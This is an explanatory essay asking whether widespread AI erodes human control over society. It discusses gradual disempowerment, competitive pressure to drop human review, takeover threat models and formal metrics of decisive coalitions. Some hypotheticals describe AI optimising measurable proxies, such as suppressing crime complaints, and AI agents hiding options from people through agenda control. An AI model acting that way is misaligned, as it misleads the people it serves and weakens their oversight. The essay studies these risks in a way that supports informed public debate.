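# Does widespread AI reduce human control over society, and compared with what past?

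## What does it mean for people to control their society?

Human control over society is the ability of people, alone or together, to decide what happens to them and to the institutions they live under. Artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do work that used to need human judgment, is now used in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and choosing what people read. People disagree about whether its spread reduces human control. Some researchers hold that people lose the ability to steer their society as machines take over more of its decisions, even if no machine ever seizes power. Others reply that people have always lived under systems that nobody fully understood or commanded, so there was no earlier state of full control to lose. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control", which covers several things, and people can have some of them without the others.

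Individual control is a person's say over her own life, such as which job to take, where to live and whether to borrow. Collective control is a group's say, through elections, legislatures and courts, over the rules that bind everybody in it. A person can have plenty of one and little of the other. Someone living under a mild dictatorship may choose her own career but have no voice in the law. A voter in a democracy may help bring about a new banking law and still fail to get a loan.

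Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, for example through a vote, an office or a signature. Effective control is the practical ability to choose an outcome, understand how it came about, contest it and reverse it. A minister who signs forty documents a day on the advice of officials has formal authority over all forty but effective control over perhaps two or three. In *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023), Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science, says that people can override a search engine's defaults but mostly don't. It is an open question whether an ability that people never use still counts as control.

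Authority and control usually separate through delegation, which means handing a decision to another person, institution or machine while keeping formal authority over it. Patients delegate to surgeons, and parliaments delegate to central banks. They need not lose much control, provided they can check the results and take the decision back. Opacity makes checking harder. A decision is opaque when those affected by it, or responsible for it, cannot find out why it came out as it did.

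Dividing effective control into choosing, understanding, contesting and reversing decisions is a working distinction, and other sources divide it differently. Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* describes agency as people's "right and/or ability" to make decisions in their own best interests, which combines formal authority with effective control. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) is closer to the four-part division. Its summary of what several hundred experts feared from AI includes the loss of people's ability to evaluate options, contest outcomes and steer their own lives. The summary doesn't list reversal separately, but a bad decision that people can't reverse stays in force even if they understand it and object to it.

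### One refused loan, four ways of deciding

In a hypothetical case, a woman who repairs boilers asks a bank to lend her 10,000 pounds for a van, and the bank refuses. She, the bank and the legislature that writes lending law each have some control over that outcome. How much control each has depends on how the bank makes its decision.

Lending decisions can be opaque even when no machine is involved. Suppose a branch manager interviews a woman who wants a loan, reads her accounts and refuses her. She chose this bank and can try another. She can also contest the decision by arguing or bringing a letter from a regular customer, and he can change his mind the same afternoon. But she may understand the decision less well than she thinks, because the manager may give a polite reason instead of the real one, and may not know himself how much her accent influenced him. The bank's directors delegated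 the decision to him and can overrule him, but with two hundred managers in separate offices, they have only a vague idea of what lending policy the bank really follows. The legislature is in an even weaker position. It can forbid managers to refuse people because of their religion, but enforcing that law requires finding out why a manager refused someone.

Now the directors replace the manager's judgment with a printed scorecard. The card awards points for years in a trade, income and a good record with past debts, and a clerk refuses anyone with fewer than 60. If the bank publishes the card, the applicant can work out that she has 56 points and that another year in business would carry her over the line. She understands the decision far better than before, but she can contest it only by correcting mistakes, since the clerk may not consider the customer's letter. The directors now choose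 one rule for every branch, know what it is, and can reverse it by printing another card. The legislature can read the card and strike out a line. But if the bank keeps the card secret, the applicant loses the chance to argue with the manager without understanding the decision any better.

When the bank uses a machine-learning model, a program works out the weights from records of past loans, and nobody at the bank sets the points. Suppose the model uses 300 facts about each applicant to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone above 6 per cent. An applicant whose estimate is 8 per cent cannot redo the calculation, and a list of the facts that counted most against her gives her only a rough idea of what would have changed the result. She can correct a wrong entry in her file, but she can do more only if the bank employs someone with the power to overrule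 the model.

The directors still choose the cut-off, the data and what the model is to predict, though nobody on their staff can fully explain why the model turned those 300 facts into an estimate of 8 per cent. The staff can, however, submit the same file a thousand times with a different postcode each time and see whether the estimate changes, a test that would have been impractical with a branch manager. A legislature could require such tests and publish the results. It would then know more about the pattern of refusals than it did when the two hundred managers made the decisions, but less about the rule than when the rule was printed on a card. The directors can easily switch the model off as long as they still have the old card and clerks who know how to use it.

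Finally, suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision, takes over all the matching of borrowers with loans. It picks three loans out of forty to show the applicant, and when she asks for the one that would pay for the van, it turns her down on the bank's behalf. She was free to choose among the three, but the loan that would have suited her best may be among the thirty-seven she never saw. Because she was never refused that loan, she has no decision to contest. Power over which options reach the people who decide, or in what order, is called agenda control.

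Her choice depends largely on whom the agent works for. An agent that worked for her and showed her all forty loans on request would give her a wider choice than she could get by walking from branch to branch. Christopher Savage, a legal and regulatory expert in Washington, told Anderson and Rainie in 2022 that he expected the opposite in most cases, because the organisations that supply such systems have an interest in steering people's decisions. The bank's directors can set the agent's goals and inspect its records, but if the agent adjusts its offers by the hour, the policy they formally control changes between board meetings. A law about refusals does not cover loans that the agent never shows. The legislature would have to regulate those omissions too, and an applicant would have no letter about them to take to court.

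How we judge any of these arrangements depends on what it replaces. If the model replaces the manager, the applicant loses a hearing, but the legislature can run a test that was impossible before. If the model replaces the published card, both lose a rule that they could read. Control can also move from one party to another without disappearing. J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, made this point when he told Anderson and Rainie that he expected people in 2035 to ask which humans are in control, whether those humans understand the systems they operate, and whether anyone holds them to account for failures.

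### The erosion view and the continuity view

According to the erosion view, widespread AI reduces people's ability, alone or together, to decide what happens to them and their society. This can happen even if no AI has goals of its own and nobody makes a foolish choice. For example, a bank that lets a model make its lending decisions saves money, its customers get an answer in a minute, and an understaffed regulator uses a second model to check the first. Formal authority doesn't change, but each step removes a point at which a person would look at a case and could say no. People who stop making decisions also lose the practice, and later the knowledge, they would need to start again. Firms and governments that hold back from using AI fall behind those that don't. After enough of these steps, voters, directors and ministers are responsible for outcomes they did not choose, cannot explain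 and do not know how to undo. In the most extreme version of this view, the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, the loss is permanent.

According to the continuity view, earlier societies already depended on opaque institutions beyond anyone's control, so AI continues an old condition. No one commands a market, and few officials understand the whole bureaucracy they work in. Anderson and Rainie report that many of their experts made a similar observation: throughout history, people have let tribal authorities, priests, bureaucrats or experts decide for them, or had no choice in the matter. On this view, the erosion argument compares AI with a degree of control that people never had. They had only partial remedies, such as courts, elections, a free press and the option of taking their business elsewhere, and they built many of these in response to powers they did not understand. The same remedies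 are available against AI, and a model that outsiders can test may be easier to correct than an official's private judgment. Someone can hold this view and still think the old condition is bad.

### How experts and the public divide

In a survey published in February 2023 by Pew Research Center and Elon University, 540 technologists, business people, researchers and activists answered a question about the design of AI systems in 2035. It asked whether designers would by then make it easy for people to control most of the decisions about their own lives that involve technology. Of the 540, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

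Those who answered no gave Anderson and Rainie roughly three kinds of reasons. They said that the companies and governments that run these systems have little incentive to share control, that people like convenience and rarely use the controls they have, and that the technology is too complex for ordinary users to direct and sometimes opaque even to its makers. Those who answered yes argued that regulation, social norms and better public understanding would bring AI under control, as they had earlier technologies, and that firms would protect their customers' agency to keep their trust. Some gave only a qualified yes, expecting more agency in some settings and less in others.

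The percentages describe only the people who answered. Pew and Elon emailed more than 10,000 invitations and encouraged recipients to pass them on, so the sample was nonrandom and self-selected. Of the respondents who gave a location, 73% were in North America. The canvassing ran from June 29 to August 8, 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew also describes the 44% who answered yes as people who "hope or expect" that designers will leave humans in control, so an unknown number of them were expressing a hope rather than a prediction.

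The split also doesn't match the two views. The question was about design, and a well-designed override does little for people who never use it. It was also about 2035, with no comparison to any earlier year, so an expert could answer no because AI will take control away or because people never had much. Matias's remarks appear among the pessimistic answers, but he expected society to keep delegating decisions to complex systems of "bureaucracy, digital record-keeping and automated decision rules", which is close to the continuity view.

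Elon University surveyed experts again between December 2025 and February 2026, this time without Pew. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* reports that 386 of the more than 4,000 people invited took part, again a nonrandom sample. The survey asked how far AI would influence, guide or control people's activities and choices once its role had grown significantly. Of the respondents, 19% answered nearly all human activity and decisions, and another 37% answered most. The total of 56% matches the 2023 figure, but this is a coincidence and doesn't show that opinion was stable. The two surveys asked different questions, and a system can influence a decision that a person still easily controls. In their written answers, the experts worried most about the loss of human agency, and Anderson and Rainie list loan approvals among the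 decisions concerned.

Surveys of the general public do use random samples, though they measure how much control people feel they have. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults. About 57% thought they had little or no control over whether AI plays a part in their lives, while 13% thought they had a good deal. The share who wanted more control was 61%, up from 55% a year earlier. Familiarity with the technology does not seem to remove this wish. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of the 1,013 AI experts who answered a 2024 survey also wanted more control. Yet 73% of the adults in the June 2025 survey were willing to let AI help at least a little with everyday tasks. Many people evidently want both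 to delegate and to stay in control, which is consistent as long as they can take the task back.

They are less sure that they will be able to. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to make people worse at difficult decisions and 19% expected it to make them better. By October 2026, in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, 62% saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Among those under 50, the figure was 67%. These answers cannot show that control has fallen, because they are fears about the future and none of the questions covered how much control people had felt over a bank manager or a tax office.

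In the survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 60% of adults wanted AI to have no role at all in decisions about how to govern the country, and 27% would accept some role. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in late September 2026. Eight in ten thought the US government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans, but 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, described in *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026), 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI.

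## Why might widespread AI take decisions out of human hands?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed arguments for the erosion view. It describes people losing control as they delegate one task after another to AI. In its account, this requires neither deliberate misuse nor a machine that deceives its makers and then seizes power, which were the concerns of most earlier writing about catastrophic risks from AI.

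The authors use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI. They do not claim that a well-aligned economy is just. Their argument has six claims:

1. People influence large systems such as economies and governments, and these systems broadly give people what they want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
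2. Two things keep the systems aligned: deliberate actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what they want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do and so make the outcomes worse.
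5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread. A company with economic power, for example, can use it to change the law.
6. If several systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in itself, and think it could also lead to human extinction.

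### Why institutions serve people at all

People use explicit steering when they deliberately try to change what an institution does, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company or buying from one whose values they share. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, service or cooperation, whether or not anyone intends it. A woman who buys coffee on her way to work isn't trying to steer the economy, but she has money because an employer needs her labour, and farmers, shippers and baristas supply the coffee because she and others like her have money.

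Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more, partly because it covers far more decisions. By their figures, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Few of the choices behind those figures are meant to steer society. Implicit alignment also works without meaningful elections. A dictator can ignore public opinion on many matters, but he needs people to staff his police and has to worry that they will join a coup. People easily overlook this kind of influence because no society has ever been without it.

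People's deliberate efforts to steer society also often depend on their labor being needed. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to withhold, which most of them earn in wages. Votes are a partial exception because the law counts them whether or not the voter has a job, though the government still has to respect the result.

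However, being needed is a weak guarantee of good treatment. An economy can rely entirely on human labour and enslave the labourers. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide while relying on people. They claim only that this reliance left people with some influence, and that systems eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

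### What could go wrong in the economy, culture and the state

AI could reduce people's influence over the economy by reducing their wages. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work that the machines could not do. People using calculators, for example, still had to decide which sums to do. If AI can make those decisions too, and can do nearly all other mental work, displaced workers have no more complex work to move into. Firms then pay for AI instead of paying wages, households have less to spend, and producers turn to whoever has money. Employers may also stop training people for work that they expect AI to do soon, which leaves people less able to compete and speeds up their replacement. The fall in wages may come with little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh,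 wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

The argument about culture draws on the study of cultural evolution, which treats ideas and practices as variants that compete to spread. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. People pass on a recipe because it is useful, and a custom that ruins a community tends to disappear with it. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, even if it harmed people.

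Their example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting. By their own account, the actual harm was small. Sydney also spread largely because people found it interesting, so the case offers little evidence that ideas can thrive without a human audience.

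Widespread AI could make governments less dependent on taxing their citizens' work. A government that lives on such taxes loses money when its citizens are ill or badly educated, and it relies on most of them to pay voluntarily. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need for citizens pushed states to become more responsive to them. If the profits of AI supplied most of the revenue, as oil does in some states today, a government would risk less by neglecting its people. It would also need fewer human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Elections could continue, but if politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, they and their voters would keep formal authority while losing much of their effective control.

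Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a healthy state tried to repair a failing economy by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, it would only move the problem. Households could buy things again, but they would depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that power in one system has often corrupted another, as when tobacco companies spent decades influencing public policy and attitudes. The tobacco case shows that harm can spread between systems, but it is poor evidence that systems corrupt each other more readily than they correct each other, since many governments later restricted smoking.

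### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off and may even grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that households receive 90 of an economy's 100 units of income. A generation later, total income is 2,000 units and households receive 180, from dividends or government payments rather than wages. Their income has doubled, but their share has fallen from 90 per cent to 9 per cent, so producers have much less reason to plan around their needs. AI-run firms with most of the other 1,820 units can outbid households for land, energy and raw materials, which remain scarce however cheap software becomes. If food and heating triple in price, households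 can buy less of them than before despite their doubled income, and their loss begins to be absolute as well as relative.

Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, because GDP would rise and public services might improve. The paper compares relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever but who are marginal within the states they live in.

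How bad this would be depends partly on values. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources toward goals they chose. Someone who cares mainly about her own life might disagree. With twice the income, she may have more say than her parents did over where she lives and how she spends her time, even though people collectively have less control.

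### How competition could produce an outcome nobody chose

Competition can take decisions out of human hands even if nobody wants that to happen. Suppose that two banks use the same model to decide on loans, and staff at each bank review the model's decisions before applicants hear them. Then one bank drops the review. It can now answer in a minute instead of two days and charge slightly less, so borrowers move to it. The other bank's directors would rather keep the review, but they are losing business, so they limit it to large loans, then to complaints, and finally close the department. If they keep the review instead, their bank shrinks until its rival has most of the customers, and most borrowers still get an unreviewed decision.

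Suppose, using invented figures, that each bank earns £10 million a year if both keep the review. If only one drops it, that bank earns £14 million and the other earns £4 million. If both drop it, each earns £8 million, because a price war passes most of the savings on to borrowers and some costly mistakes get through. A bank therefore earns more by dropping the review whatever its rival does, so both drop it and earn less than they did before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on states, because a country that insisted on human decisions in defence or economic planning could fall behind its rivals.

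These figures are based on the assumption that review costs a bank more than it saves. Review pays for itself when the chance of catching a mistake, multiplied by what the mistake would have cost the bank, is greater than the cost of the review, including business lost through delay. Suppose review costs £40 per loan and a mistake costs £10,000. If reviewers catch a mistake in one loan out of 100, review saves an average of £100 per loan, and competition favours banks that review loans. If a better model leaves reviewers only one mistake to catch per 1,000 loans, review saves an average of £10 per loan but still costs £40.

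The competition step therefore depends on the AI being fairly good, or on its mistakes appearing only after its owner has gained customers. It also depends on much of the value of human review going to people other than the firm's owners. When the bank ends review, applicants lose a hearing, staff lose practice in judging cases, and the public loses people who might have noticed a bad policy, but *L* includes only the bank's own losses.

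The other assumption is that no law intervenes. A legislature could require every bank to review refusals, so that none gains by dropping the review, or it could make banks compensate people for wrongful refusals, which would raise *L*. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on revenue from AI. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs firms, the more firms gain by evading it. A bank could technically comply by employing a reviewer who approves everything. A country that enforces strict rules may also fall behind countries that don't, so Kulveit and colleagues think that success depends on international coordination.

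### Earlier versions of the argument

The idea of an outcome that nobody chose is much older than modern AI. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the belief that technology has escaped human control, a belief he called bizarre on the surface but took seriously. He argued that people seldom choose the technical conditions they live under. Mostly they adapt to what they inherit, and many small adaptations add up to something that no one decided on.

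One of his cases comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's research on the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland. In the 1960s they replaced their dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles, which were faster. They could round up the reindeer in a single operation, so they stopped keeping close to the animals in winter, and the herds became wild. The number of reindeer fell, possibly because the motorised chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost cash to buy and maintain, and many families had to sell their animals and give up herding. A community of near equals quickly divided into winners and losers. None of the herders had chosen these results when they adopted the snowmobile.

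The snowmobile case shows how a series of sensible choices can have a result that nobody intended. It does not show that humans can lose control altogether, because the snowmobiles made no decisions and the people who benefited were other herders. Winner also explained that people may fail to organise against such a change because they often discover only after it has taken hold that it harms their interests.

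In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Christiano (2019) applied a similar idea to machine learning, which is better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they can't. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than actual safety. If it uses AI to bring the number down, the AI may suppress complaints instead of preventing crime. At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems become more complex, people can no longer fix the problems themselves, so they hand that work to AI, which again pursues something measurable. Christiano expected some states to try to slow this process but to fall behind economically and militarily. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely danger arises in a world where very few people understand the most important domains.

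Christiano was describing what might happen if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose control even if each AI system follows its instructions, because the danger comes from what firms and governments have reason to tell these systems to do. Christiano also made a concession that fits the continuity view. He wrote that in the short term, the forces that take control from people would look much like corporate lobbying or the familiar problem of getting agents to act for their employers.

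### Slow adoption and reasons to keep people in charge

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to doubt that competition will work this way. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. On their account, researchers can improve AI methods quickly, but companies take longer to turn them into useful applications, and people and organisations take longer still to adopt those applications. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is far more advanced than today's, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that evaluations of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. A high test score is therefore a poor reason for a bank to dismiss its reviewers.

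Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguish between deployment, which makes a capability available, and diffusion, which depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new model almost instantly. But nearly a year after it first offered "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, much of it for routine work such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11 per cent in 2023.

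Doctors also have strong reasons not to let a chatbot decide alone, including malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation. In the bank example, liability would raise *L*. If reviewers catch one mistake in 1,000 decisions and each review costs £40, review pays for itself once a mistake costs more than £40,000. Similarly, car makers did little about safety while the public blamed drivers for accidents, but did much more once it held manufacturers responsible and unsafe cars hurt their business.

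The figures on use are weaker evidence than the argument about liability. They are from 2023 to 2025, which is old for this field, and they describe how often people used AI, while the competition step concerns what firms do after adopting it. Use can also jump without users changing their minds. The guide reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically. Users who had ignored the option for almost a year began using it because the company changed a default.

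Gradual disempowerment could also happen if adoption is slow, since Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not rely on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Extra decades would help if people used them to write liability rules and train supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be many opportunities to do so, because AI does good or harm only when somebody deploys it, and managers, professional bodies and legislators can intervene at that point. But they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so they are partly urging people to stay in charge.

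Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that competition can be wasteful. They write that it is so strong in legal services and scientific research that productivity gains from AI escalate arms races and bring society little benefit. For example, a law firm that uses AI to file twice as many motions pressures its opponents to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect regulation and the slow pace of organisational change to limit even a very capable system. Kulveit and colleagues disagree, because they think firms and states would give up more by keeping those limits as AI improves, and so would have more reason to remove them.

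The guide's answer to this disagreement also has limits. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own design. They also thought it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. But they acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. They also declined to predict what would follow the advanced but still supervised AI described in their essay. The most serious parts of the disempowerment argument, in which people no longer do work that anybody needs, may concern that later period.

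Even before then, it is unclear how much control the supervisors would have. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of a chief executive's decision-making, though its author worries about having misunderstood him. The post asks what human brains will do once machines replace them as engines replaced muscles. Supervising the machines would give people effective control only if they could understand what the machines do and overrule them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could, because AI may work too quickly and on too large a scale for close oversight.

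### Which premises are empirical and which are assumed

Figures for wages and consumer spending support the claim that economies and governments now rely on people. It is much harder to test whether this reliance is why they serve people. Nobody has observed what happens when this implicit alignment disappears, so Kulveit and colleagues have to argue from partial cases such as oil states.

*Gradual Disempowerment* claims that institutions broadly satisfy people today, but this depends partly on what counts as "broadly", and the paper admits that it often lacks outside reference points for measuring it. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper's framework depends on institutions healthy enough to notice and correct their own failures. If institutions are already less healthy than that, AI has less alignment to erode, as the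 continuity view would suggest, but people would also be less able to respond to whatever AI does.

Whether firms drop human review is also an empirical question, and the answer will differ between industries depending on what a mistake costs the firm, how often reviewers catch mistakes and what the law requires. Kulveit and colleagues use economic reasoning to support the premise that firms will drop it, but give no data on how often firms that adopt AI stop reviewing its decisions. The claims that AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for nearly all human work and that people will not be able to reverse the process are also still assumptions. Even without those two claims, the argument supports the narrower conclusion that people lose one of their means of influencing an institution when it stops needing their work.

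## Can a loss of collective control be defined precisely?

People can't tell whether they are losing influence over an institution unless they can measure that influence. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, write that no widely accepted metrics exist for this, and they propose three. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. Their model covers collective control, so it applies to a board, legislature or electorate that must reach one decision for everybody, but not to a borrower choosing her own loan.

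### Decisive coalitions and the three metrics

The model draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group turns its members' preferences into a joint decision. In a typical problem, each member ranks the options, and a rule such as majority voting turns those rankings into the group's choice. Wikipedia's *Arrow's impossibility theorem* also lists markets and constitutions among the procedures the theory covers. The French mathematician Condorcet worked on such problems in the eighteenth century, but according to Patty and Penn (2015), in *Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, the modern field began when Duncan Black rediscovered his work in the 1940s.

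In this theory, a coalition is any set of participants, even if they have never met. A coalition is decisive if its members can determine a collective choice by agreeing, regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive after losing any one member. Some coalitions are decisive only on certain questions, such as a finance committee that can set the budget but has no say over hiring.

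On a five-person board that decides everything by majority vote, any three members who agree can pass a motion. Every group of three, four or five is therefore decisive, which makes 16 decisive coalitions. Only the 10 groups of three are minimal, because any larger group can lose a member and still win.

Moon and Boudreaux's three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition. On this board, the minimal size is three and the composition is entirely human. One simple measure of the distribution is the number of minimal coalitions each director belongs to. Each belongs to six of the 10, so no director has a special position.

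Now suppose the board gives its chair a veto. A winning group then needs the chair and any two of the other four directors, so there are six minimal coalitions. Their size and composition are unchanged, since each still has three members, all human. Their distribution has changed, because the chair belongs to all six and each of the other directors to only three.

### Fewer human deciders and AI systems as deciders

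Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in making decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who belongs to the decisive groups. In AI agenda control, AI systems affect which options reach the people who decide.

Human disenfranchisement on the five-person board could mean that two directors leave and nobody replaces them, because software now does their work. Two votes out of three now win, so the board has three minimal coalitions of two people each. The two who left have lost all their control, but each remaining director needs only one ally instead of two. A smaller minimal coalition therefore means that fewer people can decide for everyone, but also that those who remain have more power. Some measures would stay the same, such as the share of possible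 groups that are decisive, which is exactly half on a board of three or five.

Under AI enfranchisement, AI systems would take over the two seats. The board would still have 10 minimal coalitions of three members, but only one would be all human. Six would consist of two people and one AI system, and three would consist of one person and both AI systems. The three people could still pass any measure without the AI systems, but only if all three agreed, whereas before, a measure could pass even if two people dissented.

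If the board keeps majority rule and gives more seats to AI, the 10 minimal coalitions divide as follows.

| Seats held by AI | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI seat removes six all-human coalitions, the second removes three and the third removes one. But the third seat makes the biggest difference, because it leaves people unable to pass anything without an AI system's vote and lets the AI systems pass anything without a person's. Moon and Boudreaux say that their metrics can help detect a loss that speeds up. In this example, the number of all-human coalitions falls by less with each seat as the board approaches the most serious change, so an observer who watched only that number might relax too early.

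These counts also assume that members vote independently. If both AI seats run the same model, the two systems may always vote together. They then act as one member with two votes and need only one person's vote to win. There are then four minimal coalitions: the AI pair with any one of the three people, and the three people together. The AI pair belongs to three of the four, while each person belongs to two.

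It can also be hard to say who is a member of a deciding group. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes enfranchisement as AI systems "effectively" becoming members. An AI system with a seat and a vote is clearly a member. The answer is less clear if five human directors each receive a recommendation from an AI adviser and nearly always follow it. All 10 minimal coalitions are human if membership means formal authority, but the adviser may be deciding most questions alone if it means effective control. Anyone applying the model has to choose between these descriptions before counting coalitions, and needs evidence about behaviour to do so, such as how often people override the adviser.

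Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. On the board with two AI seats, a rule could require at least two human votes to pass any motion. This would remove the three coalitions of one person and both AI systems, leaving seven. But two human directors could satisfy the rule without using any judgment, like the bank reviewer who approves everything.

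### Agenda control

A person or machine can sometimes decide the outcome of a vote without having a vote. Suppose three voters have to choose between A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If they vote on two options at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever option the group chooses, a majority would prefer another. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, also called a voting cycle.

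To get a result, someone has to set the order of the votes. If the group first votes on A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can pick the winner. Everyone still has the same number of votes, and any two voters are still a decisive coalition.

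The voters could defend themselves by looking ahead. Suppose C comes last and everyone knows how the others rank the options. The first voter prefers A to B, but she can see that if A wins the first round, it will lose to C, which she likes least. She therefore votes for B, which wins the round and goes on to beat C. Voting this way changes which order produces which winner, but a chair who expects it can still produce any of the three. If he wants B, he puts C last, and if he wants C, he puts A last.

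The chair's power depends on the voters disagreeing. If two of the three rank B first, B wins in every voting order. The chair is therefore not decisive in the strict sense, which would require that he get his way whatever everyone else wants. A count of decisive coalitions under that definition would leave out his power over the order of votes, no matter how often the voters' rankings formed a cycle.

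The result is different if he can keep an option off the list altogether. Suppose an AI assistant screens proposals for the three voters, who can vote only on those it passes on. Two voters who agree on B can no longer adopt it by themselves, because the assistant may never show it to them. There are now three minimal coalitions for adopting a proposal, each made up of the assistant and two voters. By this count, the assistant has a veto over every change, though it has no vote. The metrics can capture this kind of agenda control, but only if the person applying them knows about the screening and counts whoever does it as a participant.

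A loss of collective control may be difficult to define precisely. Boudreaux told RAND that he considers agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people would not know about the options that an AI had excluded. Agenda control resembles what happened to the borrower whose agent showed her three loans out of forty, except that a whole group chooses from the short list.

### The end state and Arrow's dictator

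Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state of agency erosion, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This resembles an idea the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. As Patty and Penn summarise Arrow's theorem, any voting system with three or more options that meets certain minimal conditions of fairness will sometimes fail to produce a rational outcome.

In its usual form, the theorem concerns rules that turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. Arrow asked for a rule with these properties:

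- It works for every combination of rankings that members might have.
- It gives a consistent ranking, so that if the group puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of members, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships. A dictator in this sense is a member whose preference between any two options becomes the group's preference, whatever the others want.

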